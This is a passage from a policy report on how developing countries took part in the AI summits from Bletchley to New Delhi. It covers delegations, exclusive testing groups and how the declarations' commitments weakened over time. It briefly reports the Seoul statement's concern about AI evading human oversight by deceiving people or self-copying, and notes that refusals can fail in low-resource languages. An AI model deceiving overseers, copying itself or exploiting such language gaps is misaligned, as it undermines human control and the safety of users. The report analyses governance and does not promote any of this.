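Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, was also in Paris that week. According to *#WeekInReview* (2025), from Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, Tijani joined Tinubu's meeting there with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, about using AI to support economic growth. That meeting does not show that Tinubu attended the summit, so the table lists Tijani as Nigeria's most senior delegate.

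In Paris, as in Seoul, attendance and signatures did not match. Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Mauritius attended but are missing from the list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Cambodia, Djibouti, Indonesia and Mexico are on the list, but no delegate from any of them has been identified.

### New Delhi

India did publish names. Greater Kashmir's *Global leaders to attend India–AI Impact Summit 2026 in New Delhi* (2026) lists 20 leaders due to attend at Modi's invitation, and The Tribune's *20 world leaders to gather for India AI Impact Summit* (2026) attributes the announcement to India's foreign ministry. Seven of the 20 came from the four regions:

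| Region | Presidents and prime ministers | Vice-presidents | Countries represented at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Mauritius | Seychelles | 2 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil | Bolivia, Guyana | 3 of 33 |
| South Asia, without the host | Bhutan, Sri Lanka | – | 2 of 7 |
| Southeast Asia | – | – | 0 of 10 |

Eleven of the other 13 leaders came from Europe, and one each from Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. European leaders therefore outnumbered visiting leaders from all four regions combined at the first summit in the Global South. The World Bank classifies two of the seven countries, Guyana and Seychelles, as high-income.

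The forecast list seems to have been accurate. *Modi hosts global leaders as India AI Impact Summit opens* (2026), from the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM, names six of the seven among the guests Modi received. It omits President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, but this is weak evidence that he stayed away, because the article gives only some of the names and Lula had a state visit to India planned for the same week. The table marks him as announced.

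Some reports gave higher totals than the 20 leaders listed in the announcement. Capital FM refers to over 20 heads of state, and StratNews Global's *New Delhi Rolls Out Red Carpet For Largest Global Meet On AI* (2026) had predicted 22 heads of state and government. Going by the titles in the announcement, 15 of the 20 were presidents or prime ministers, three were vice-presidents, and the other two were the hereditary prince of Liechtenstein and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi.

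Ministers are harder to count. Shortly before the leaders arrived, *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster News On AIR, reported that ministerial delegations from over 45 countries were expected. Capital FM later reported 60 ministers. Both figures can be right, because a country may send more than one minister. Neither source names the ministers, so they cannot be assigned to regions, and many of the "unknown" entries in the table may well be ministers.

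Some governments had only officials at the India summit at the start of the week. Adhana (2026), in *Global South Cooperation Takes Centre Stage at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, interviewed Irene Karungi Sekitoleko, a senior infrastructure engineer at Uganda's ICT ministry, and Maxwell Ababio, head of technology and ethics at Ghana's Data Protection Commission. Kautsarina Adam spoke for Indonesia, but the article places her at the "Ministry of ICT and National Guidance", which is Uganda's ministry, so her actual post is uncertain. The interviews appeared on 16 February, three days before the leaders' sessions, so more senior colleagues could have arrived later.

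### What rank can show

A senior delegate can be a sign that AI matters to the government at home, though not necessarily that the country has an AI strategy. Rwanda adopted a national AI policy in April 2023 and set aside about $76.5 million for it over five years, according to Condia, and it sent its ICT minister to Bletchley that November. Nigeria sent a minister of the same rank before it had a national AI strategy, although Tijani had announced a plan to write one.

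Rank should also affect what a delegate can commit to, since a minister can usually promise more than an engineer. It matters less for the declarations, which officials settle in advance, so projects that need money or staff are a better test of its effect. MAP reported that Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were among the founding members of Current AI, a $400 million partnership for public-interest AI launched in Paris. At least three of the four had a minister in the city, which suggests that rank may have mattered, although their officials may have settled membership beforehand too.

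Ties to the host can explain the visits of five of the seven leaders just as well. Bhutan and Sri Lanka are India's neighbours, Mauritius and Seychelles are island states in the Indian Ocean, and Mauritius and Guyana have large populations of Indian descent. An invitation from Modi might have been reason enough for these leaders to travel, whatever the subject of the summit. Only Bolivia's vice-president had neither an obvious link of this kind nor a state visit.

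Brazil's visit to Paris shows how hard it is to separate the motives for attending. On 10 February 2025 Mauro Vieira, the foreign minister, spoke substantively about AI on a summit panel on effective and inclusive governance. He warned that democracies could suffer serious consequences if a few actors controlled AI without checks. He called for an international process that involved the UN and adequately represented developing countries, according to O Mundo Diplomático.

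Later that day, Vieira met his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot. According to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Brazil* (2025), they discussed the UN oceans conference that France would host in Nice that year, the COP30 climate conference that Brazil would host in Belém, and how to coordinate their efforts on the environment. They also discussed Venezuela and other international crises.

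As Brazil's foreign minister, Vieira was a sensible choice both for a panel on global governance and for the meeting with Barrot, so his presence alone does not show how much weight Brazil gave to AI. The science minister would have had the same formal rank and perhaps more expertise in AI, but would have been less useful in the talks on Venezuela.

The same caution applies to Brazil's apparent upgrade from sending its foreign minister to Paris to sending its president to New Delhi. The Statesman's *Macron, Lula da Silva among 20 world leaders* puts Lula's state visit at 18–22 February, with the summit on the 19th and 20th, so most of the visit was for other business.

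Chile's bilateral business in Paris was about AI. Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister, presented a Franco-Chilean AI centre at Chile's embassy, according to *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) by Inria Chile, the Chilean arm of France's national computing research institute. The plans include a body of data for languages with few digital resources, shared computing infrastructure and internships for students from both countries. The bilateral talks strengthen the case that the minister came for AI, but they also suggest that a partnership with France mattered at least as much to Chile as the summit's joint text.

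### Who spoke and who chaired

India is the only one of the 105 countries known to have chaired a summit or one of its main sessions. Modi gave the opening address in Paris, according to *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing by the US–India business forum USISPF. A year later he opened the main proceedings in New Delhi as host.

South Korea and Britain, the hosts in Seoul, chaired both the leaders' session and the ministers' session, the latter under Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, and Britain's Michelle Donelan. Under the British programme, only "a limited number of participants" were to report on their Bletchley commitments in the leaders' session. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian government there. Uy made a statement for the Philippines promising to support safety, innovation and inclusivity together, but it is unclear whether he delivered it in the session or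 issued it afterwards.

In a speech at Bletchley, Tijani called AI a historic opportunity to widen access to knowledge for global development, and urged safe, ethical and inclusive development. The main record of the first day's roundtables is *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which the UK government published as chair of the summit after discussing the points with the chair of each table. It summarises themes, so it is little help in working out which government said what.

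The Paris programme gave more developing countries speaking roles, though mostly outside the leaders' meeting. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists a broad forum on 10 February and the meeting of heads of state and government on 11 February. Vieira's panel was on the first day. Etcheverry was due to open an official side event on public-interest AI, according to *Franco-Chilean Center on AI*, the programme from the Paris university ENS-PSL. She said Chile also had a seat on the summit's organising committee. That may have given the country more influence over the agenda than a speaking slot would.

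African ministers held their own discussions on data centres, skills, funding and regulation, according to Dalberg. Africa had about 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and 37% of its population was online, against a global average of 67%. Dalberg called Africa's representation strong and noted that start-ups, young people and academics took part as well as governments. On the leaders' day, the plainest public statement of the poorer countries' position came from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. He told the leaders that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead, according to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in France, 10-12 February*.

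Sri Lanka's president, Anura Kumara Dissanayake, addressed the summit in New Delhi and argued that technology should elevate cultural values and human capabilities, not erode them. The Tribune's *World leaders calls for trust, balance and stronger global cooperation* (2026) reported his remarks from his social media post. It is unclear whether the vice-presidents of Bolivia, Guyana and Seychelles also spoke, and their speaking time cannot be compared with that of the European leaders without a full speaking list.

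### Cost, visas, staff and dates

Governments seldom explain why they stayed away, so most of the evidence on obstacles is indirect. The most obvious obstacle is the cost of travel. Each summit has been on a different continent from most of the 105 countries, and a minister rarely travels alone. New Zealand's small delegation could rely on its diplomats in New Delhi, but a poor country with no embassy in the host's capital would have to do the same work with fewer people.

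Staffing may limit attendance as much as money does. In many of these governments one minister covers telecommunications, digital services and AI, and in Chile the same minister is also responsible for science. A week at a summit takes that minister away from all other work. Governments can reduce the time lost by combining meetings. Smart Africa, a network of 40 African countries that promotes digital development, held a closed meeting of its ministers alongside the Paris summit, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum's Program*. This may partly explain why so many African digital ministers were in Paris.

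Visas seem to be a bigger problem for people outside government, as they were at Bletchley, and Geneva could raise similar difficulties. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes Geneva as one of the world's most expensive cities and asks for meaningful support for the participants who need it most.

The dates of the New Delhi summit created another obstacle. Lunar New Year fell on 17 February 2026, and Ramadan began on the 18th or 19th, depending on the country. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, argued that the clash kept important participants away. One would expect the effect to be strongest in Southeast Asia, since Vietnam celebrates the new year and Indonesia, Malaysia and Brunei have Muslim majorities. No leader from the region was on India's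 list.

That fits Nelson's point but does not prove it. The Paris summit avoided both holidays, yet no Southeast Asian leader is known to have attended it either. Two Muslim-majority countries, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, sent leaders to New Delhi despite Ramadan. The dates probably made attendance harder for some governments, and may have affected officials and campaigners more than leaders, who can fly in for a day.

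### Civil society and the 600,000 visitors

The organisers of the New Delhi summit reported that about 600,000 people attended in person, according to CiOL's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Sees $200 Billion in Commitments* (2026). Alanoca and Okolo compare that figure with just over 1,000 participants in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. The comparison overstates how much larger the New Delhi summit was, because its total included visitors to a public exhibition with more than 850 exhibitors, while the earlier figures were mostly for invited guests.

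Alanoca and Okolo's main criticism is that the summit was much more selective than it appeared from the attendance figures. They report that Nelson welcomed it as the first summit in the series open to people without an invitation. But she also pointed out that civil society groups were excluded from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of large technology companies attended. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

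One badly placed panel is weak evidence by itself, but their argument is stronger where it relies on an Indian digital rights group's analysis of the whole agenda, which Amber Sinha discussed in Tech Policy Press. In their view, the organisers promised to "democratise" AI but left little room for questions about who controls it, who benefits from it and who is accountable for harm. They worry that without campaigners present, companies can define terms such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" unchallenged. A developing country might then call its AI sovereign while running it on a foreign company's closed system that its officials cannot inspect.

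CiOL's report supports the narrower claim about access. The organisers closed the venue to the public on 19 February, the fourth day, for Modi's visit, and people who had registered for that day complained. Delegates and journalists also described long queues and conflicting entry rules. Most of the 600,000 visitors therefore could not attend on the day Modi and other leaders spoke. Any host would have needed some restrictions to protect so many leaders, but security does not explain why the companies' executives had a place in the main discussions and civil society groups did not.

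The organisers do not appear to have answered the Brookings article. Their published figures cover the size of the event, but not how many civil society delegates came from developing countries or how many of those delegates had access to the leaders' sessions.

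## The smaller groups inside the summits

At each of the first two summits, a wide group of governments endorsed the main text, which was a declaration at Bletchley and a ministers' statement in Seoul. A core group of ten countries and the EU also agreed separate texts. At Bletchley, they agreed a statement on testing frontier models, and in Seoul, the Seoul Declaration and its annex on cooperation in AI safety science. Singapore is the only member of the core group from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

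About two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the UK government announced that Rishi Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" on the second day while Michelle Donelan met her foreign counterparts. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) describes two sessions under Sunak. In the first, senior representatives of governments and international bodies would discuss priorities for the next five years. Company heads, academics and civil society would join them for the second, which would cover the testing plan. The newspaper's list of governments matches the core group except for Canada, which appears only in the final statement.

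The other ministers met in parallel roundtables, where they discussed election disinformation, public services, skills and the UN's development goals, according to the UK government's summaries. One roundtable also covered the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Developing countries could therefore discuss these risks on both days, but the testing plan came from Sunak's sessions.

In Seoul, the hosts invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia to the leaders' session, along with the heads of several international organisations (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*). The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the ten countries and the EU that were also listed in the Bletchley testing statement. Australia joined the declaration but not the leaders' session, according to *Prime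 Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The table compares the two lists. For contrast, it also includes the ten countries that adopted a charter on public-interest AI at the Paris summit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* (2025).

| Governments | Bletchley testing statement, 2 November 2023 | Seoul Declaration and annex, 21 May 2024 | Paris Charter, 11 February 2025 |
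|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States, EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria | No | No | Yes |
| Finland, Slovenia, Switzerland | No | No | Yes |

### What the core group agreed

The Bletchley statement is about safety testing, which checks whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as ones that threaten national security. Under the UK government's text, each government would make sure that outside evaluators tested the frontier models developed in its country, before and after release. Governments would also invest in their own testing capacity, exchange skills, lend each other staff, and work towards shared methods and eventually shared standards.

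Ten company participants joined them: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK chair's summary.

People in Kenya use frontier models that companies build elsewhere. The plan gave such countries no part in testing the models. Governments with test results would share them with countries where a model was to be deployed if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", but in practice they would decide what met that condition. The statement said that the governments of those countries remained responsible for protecting their own citizens, but it is hard to protect people from a model's hidden abilities without knowing what the tests found.

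The Seoul Declaration is broader and vaguer. Leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity interrelated goals, backed the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test and study advanced models. They also recognised that AI would affect all states and, in a session that included no developing country, promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of how to govern it.

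The annex, called the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, has more practical content. It lists steps the institutes "may" take together:

- share information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitor harms and safety incidents
- exchange tests and datasets, or build them jointly
- set up shared technical resources for research.

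The signatories also said they aimed to develop a network of institutes among "key partners", a term they did not define. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* presented this as the main result of the day.

The smaller group's agreement at Seoul also had a higher rank than the wider group's. President Yoon Suk Yeol called the Seoul Declaration a summit-level agreement that built on a ministerial one at Bletchley, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. The wider group's text was still a ministers' statement.

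### The promise to developing countries

The Bletchley statement ends by saying that participants would, "as appropriate", "look to support the development of safety testing capabilities with developing country partners". The wording is noncommittal. It sets no date or sum of money, and it names no country as a partner or as responsible for finding one.

The promise seems to have had little effect. A week later, the British government's report to Parliament described the testing plan at some length without mentioning the promise. The report did mention AI for Development, the programme for Africa, but neither the report nor the chair's summary links that programme to testing frontier models. In Seoul, the core group acknowledged the Bletchley testing statement in its annex but did not repeat the promise. In their own statement, the ministers offered developing countries cooperation on research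 and talent, again without mentioning testing.

The best evidence of follow-through is that Kenya was a founding member of the institutes' network, which launched in November 2024 (Government of Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The Bletchley promise does not appear to have led to a dedicated fund or training scheme, though British officials may have helped individual governments without announcing it.

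Developing countries did get a role in reviewing the science. The governments at Bletchley backed an expert report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and each was to nominate someone to its advisory panel. This let Brazil, India, Kenya and the other developing countries comment on the published evidence about dangerous models, but it did not give them access to the models or to the unpublished results of government tests.

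### How the hosts explained the lists

Britain described the smaller group in several ways. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* called its members "leading AI nations", a description of their technical ability. The chair's summary referred to an "existing close partnership" between the participating countries and companies. Two other descriptions were political. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the members "like-minded governments", and VOA reported that Britain described the countries as having "shared values".

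China is the obvious case for distinguishing leading AI nations from like-minded ones, since it was the former but not the latter. It is missing from the testing statement. In the same speech, Sunak repeated his case for inviting China to the wider summit and, minutes later, announced a testing agreement without it.

China may not have missed the whole second day. Reuters reported that the talks did not include Chinese representatives. But Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray wrote in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended closed-door meetings of government leaders that day, and that nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. Both accounts could be right if Wu attended one of the parallel meetings. Either way, China did not join the testing plan.

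South Korea was also asked about China, and an official at the presidential office said that "the invitation was discussed mainly among those who attended" Bletchley, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. This explains little, because China had attended Bletchley, as had Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The official probably meant the people in Sunak's sessions on the second day. If so, Seoul copied the list for those sessions, and the hosts never gave a separate reason for leaving out the developing countries.

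The hosts also could not blame a lack of space, as they had for Bletchley as a whole, because the leaders met online. The meeting lasted an hour and 42 minutes, so speaking time was short, but The Asia Business Daily names 11 people from companies and a private foundation among the participants, including Elon Musk and the heads of Samsung and Anthropic. One or two of those places could have gone to India or Kenya.

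The British summaries record no objection from India, Brazil or Kenya to the smaller groups, but the summaries seldom attribute a point to any government. Governments also had reasons not to object publicly, since they had just received a scarce invitation and could hope for a larger role at the next summit.

Some criticism came from attendees. On the first day, Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, called for wider participation, including from the Global South, and pointed to research suggesting that generative AI would widen global divides (Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*). The Netherlands was at Bletchley but outside the core group. On the second day, Amba Kak, a civil society delegate, told the leaders and executives that a handful of companies risked further entrenching their dominance (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, 2023). Her concern was the power of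 companies over society, and it would have applied even if every government had been in the room.

### A different group in Paris

The smaller group that formed around the Paris summit shares only two members, France and Germany, with the core group. An early version of the Paris Statement, from the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, lists nine founding members of a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator": Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Switzerland joined them in the charter. Half of the ten charter countries are from the four regions, including three from Africa but none from Southeast Asia.

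The groups also had different purposes, with the core group trying to find out whether the most capable models were dangerous and the Paris group trying to fund AI that serves the public. The Paris group's main vehicle, Current AI, started with $400 million for datasets, open-source tools and ways to audit AI systems, with priorities such as healthcare and linguistic diversity, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reports that Current AI's founder, Martin Tisné, feared that a few firms with closed models could end up with most of the power over AI, and saw open-source software as an alternative.

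A government can contribute to this work without having a frontier AI company or a testing laboratory. Nigeria, for instance, can help build datasets in its own languages, and probably knows better than the core group which ones are missing. The work overlaps somewhat with the earlier agreements, because Current AI also covers auditing and the French foreign ministry includes safety tools among the projects it could fund. But joining did not give a country access to unreleased models or the results of government tests.

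India's position is unclear. The early version of the Paris Statement lists India as a founding member, and India adopted the charter, which the French foreign ministry describes as a commitment to support Current AI. But India is not among the nine country partners listed in Current AI's launch announcement. India may have supported the principles without joining the partnership, or the announcement may have been incomplete.

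Current AI also had tiers of partners. At launch it listed Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria as "country partners", and the French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropic organisations as "core partners". The labels may mean little, because the announcement does not give each partner's contribution or voting rights. But France was the only government among the core partners, and President Emmanuel Macron, commenting on the launch, mentioned AI ecosystems "in France and Europe" before innovation in the rest of the world. It is unclear how much of the $400 million the developing countries could direct.

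### Closed doors and frontier models in New Delhi

India promoted its summit as open. "This is not a closed room conversation", the Press Information Bureau (2026) said in a passage about keeping the exhibition open for an extra day. Before the summit, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) said that company heads and heads of state were expected to join closed-door events. The two descriptions are compatible, because the public could visit the exhibition while the leaders held their own meetings.

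It is harder to say whether any of those meetings was a restricted session on frontier models. No agreement between governments like the one at Bletchley has come to light, but this is weak evidence that no such session took place, because a private discussion that produced no text would leave little trace. The public documents suggest that governments had become less interested in the subject. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention frontier AI, as IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes, and the American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright.

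AI companies made a side agreement called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, they voluntarily promised to publish insights from anonymised data on how people use AI, and to improve the testing of models in different languages and contexts. In Seoul, 16 companies had promised much more. They agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. IAPS adds that some of those 16 had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised.

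IAPS sees the change as a retreat, which is fair if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. But for many of the 105 countries, the New Delhi promise on languages may be more immediately useful. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Hausa or Bengali, and the Bletchley testing statement does not address languages.

India did join one exclusive group during the summit, Pax Silica. According to Nolan, this American-led alliance, which includes Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, aims to secure the supply of semiconductors and compete with China. It deals with chips and manufacturing, so it is not a successor to the testing group. But India's membership shows that a large developing country can join a small group of American partners when it has something they want, in this case a big market and a strategic position in Asia.

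Discussion of frontier safety continued mostly at side events. AI Safety Connect, a non-governmental organiser, brought together about 250 people from governments, companies and research on 18 February, according to ANI's *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026). It also planned a panel for ministers on coordinating AI safety. At one of its events, its founders asked companies to treat governments outside the great powers as "co-authors rather than consumers" of safety standards, as Asianet Newsable's *Industry leaders discuss AI safety responsibility in New Delhi event* reports. Developing countries lacked much the same role at Bletchley, but the organisers of a side event can only request it on their behalf, not grant it.

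Technical cooperation had by then moved away from the summits. The American safety institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was still convening the international network in March 2026, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). A government that wants to influence how others test frontier models may now gain more from joining that network than from attending the next leaders' session.

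### Able to test, or simply trusted?

On a charitable reading, the core group brought together the states able to test models, and some of the evidence supports this. Britain and the United States were setting up safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and most of the companies were American. Singapore, the only Southeast Asian member, agreed that week to build testing tools with Britain under a technology partnership the two had signed earlier in the year. The ability to test models may well be why Singapore was included and Indonesia was not.

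The ten company participants at Bletchley came from only the United States, Britain and France, so the presence of companies does not explain why Australia and Italy were on the list. Testing was also mostly a plan. The governments undertook to invest in it "depending on their circumstances", a kind of promise that India or Brazil could have made too. Germany said officially that it was "interestedly taking notice" of the new British institute. South Korea was still planning its own institute when it hosted the summit in May 2024.

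Trust is a better explanation. The list consists of the G7, the EU and three close partners of the United States, which matches Sunak's phrase about like-minded governments. Choosing members this way has practical advantages, because test results can show how to misuse a model and companies are more willing to give access to unreleased products to governments that keep secrets. These are reasons to limit who sees sensitive results, but they don't justify excluding Kenya or India from work on general methods and standards. The core group meant those to apply widely and could have discussed them without revealing anything secret.

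Neither text is binding or gave governments the power to stop a release, and the companies took part voluntarily. It is therefore too strong to say, as the harsher reading does, that the core group kept the important decisions for itself. The later membership of the institute network also counts against the idea of a closed group. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Kenya became a member, while Germany and Italy, which had both signed the network's founding text, did not.

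The core group did keep a head start. Its members could exchange staff, compare tests and begin to shape common standards while most developing countries had to wait for published results. That advantage was modest in 2023, when hardly anyone had much experience testing frontier models. It would grow if the first methods became standard, since countries that join later usually have to accept rules others have already written.

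## What each declaration asked governments to endorse

For most developing countries, the main declaration was the only intergovernmental text they were asked to sign at a summit. Its wording, and therefore what a signature meant, changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. Governments that endorsed both the first and last declarations agreed at Bletchley that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but in New Delhi they agreed only that it was important to better understand "potential security aspects".

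The quotations below come from the Bletchley Declaration as the UK government published it, the ministers' statement from the AI Seoul Summit, the final Paris Statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) and the New Delhi Declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026).

| Subject | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk from frontier models | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks could be posed", for example by help with biological weapons | None named; calls the earlier summits "essential" to cooperation on safety | None named; understanding "potential security aspects remains important" |
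| Duties of developers | "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | "the particular responsibility of developers" | None; notes earlier "voluntary commitments" | None; recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Duties of states | "risk-based policies across our countries" | "establish frameworks for managing risks" | "continue the work on AI transparency" | "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" |
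| Access and capacity for developing countries | Welcomes policies that "could help developing countries" | Joint research and training, "including with developing countries" | "assist developing countries in artificial intelligence capacity-building" | "affordability of and access to AI resources" for "all countries" |
| Follow-up | "meeting again in 2024" | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | A UN dialogue and scientific panel, and events in Kigali and elsewhere | "continued cooperation", with no date |

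Counting a few words in the four texts gives a similar picture:

| Word or phrase | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "risk", including plurals and compounds | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| "resolve", as in "we resolve to" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| "human rights" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| "developing countries" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Paris and New Delhi texts are shorter than the first two, but not nearly enough to explain these differences. None of the four was binding, so the ten uses of "voluntary" in the New Delhi text had no legal effect, but they made it harder to claim later that a signatory had promised something.

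### Severe risk and who should act on it

The Bletchley Declaration expressed concern about both misuse and loss of control of AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It gave developers of unusually powerful systems a special responsibility for safety, including testing, and left each government to write policies suited to its own circumstances and laws.

This required little of Rwanda or Chile, which had no frontier developers to regulate. They also gained a written acknowledgement from the developers' home governments that these companies had a special responsibility.

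The ministers' statement in Seoul was more specific. It named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release used firmer wording, describing this as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

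The Seoul statement also gave developing countries a small regulatory role. Ministers recognised a role in promoting outside evaluations only for models developed in their own jurisdictions, which in practice excluded Kenya and the Philippines. But they accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier models available or in use in their jurisdictions, which on a plain reading applies to almost every country with an internet connection.

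The Paris Statement has one short paragraph on safety and does not mention thresholds. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft the week before the summit, noted that the Seoul deadline was about to pass without any proposals. It also reported that Anne Bouverot, who led France's preparation for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Her view may explain the omission better than the other signatories' wishes do. In Seoul, eight developing countries had endorsed the work on thresholds, but it is unclear whether any of them asked France to continue it.

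The New Delhi text does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of industry-led measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), described the declaration as cautious about dangers ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, though the declaration names none of these.

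### Access, capacity and follow-up

On help for developing countries, Bletchley's signatories only welcomed policies that "could" be useful. The Seoul ministers were somewhat more practical. They committed to promoting AI education and training, and recognised a need for joint research with developing countries. They also encouraged those countries to take part in "joint efforts and discussions", mainly on the UN's development goals rather than frontier safety.

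In Seoul's safety section, ministers recognised that testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. This was probably more useful to developing countries than the general statements about inclusion.

The Paris statement put access first, with reducing digital divides at the top of its list of priorities. The signatories stressed the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build AI capacity. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, and acknowledged the African Union's continental AI strategy alongside the work of the OECD and the G7. Of the four declarations, Paris made the strongest offer on access because it came with a project, the public-interest AI platform.

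Much of the New Delhi Declaration is about access to AI and its spread, but it refers to "all countries" and never uses the phrase "developing countries". India may have preferred a universal text, or other governments may have resisted wording that implied a duty to help poorer ones, but neither explanation is documented.

Its operative phrase is "take note", which appears six times. In diplomacy, taking note of something means acknowledging that it exists without approving it or promising to join. The signatories took note of these projects, among others:

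- the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for promoting access to basic AI resources
- the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries could copy
- a network connecting institutions that use AI in science.

They also "recognize" the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. It had not yet launched publicly when DGA Group reviewed the summit in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). A health ministry or a small company could benefit from any of these projects, but the declaration does not commit any government or company to paying for computing power, which is usually the expensive part.

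Follow-up also became vaguer. The Bletchley signatories looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did. The Seoul ministers set themselves a deadline for the thresholds, but the thresholds then disappeared from the agenda. The ministers also looked forward to the final version of the international scientific report on AI safety. According to Brookings, a new edition of that report came out before the New Delhi summit.

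In Paris, the signatories reaffirmed a commitment to a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, two UN projects that governments had already agreed on in the Global Digital Compact. This was probably the most useful follow-up for the many countries that had never attended a summit, since they all have a seat in the General Assembly. The Assembly had confirmed the panel's 40 members by February 2026. The New Delhi text mentions neither the UN nor a next meeting.

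### How a host produces a declaration

The process is much the same at each summit for which drafts or procedural papers are available. The host writes a draft, circulates it for comment and revises it. Near the end, other governments can do little except accept or decline the text.

Britain sent Bletchley attendees a draft dated 16 October 2023 and aimed to settle the wording by the 25th, a week before the summit, according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). If the draft went out on the day it was dated, governments had nine days to read it, consult other ministries and reply, which is not long for a ministry with two or three people working on AI.

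France started earlier. Groups from governments, companies, academia and civil society had been suggesting results for the summit since June 2024, according to a note that the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs sent to EU ministers that November. Bouverot reported regularly to an international steering committee that included governments "from all continents". The note does not name those governments or mention the committee having any power over the text.

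The EU's handling of the Paris Statement is the best-documented case of governments commenting on a draft. On 2 December 2024, the Council authorised the European Commission to negotiate. The Commission showed drafts to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written feedback, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Austria, for example, filed comments on 31 January. The version of 4 February had "been revised to reflect the feedback", so member states had some influence on the wording.

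The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) then required member states to "answer YES or NO". They could attach their own statements, as Italy did, but could not amend the text at that stage.

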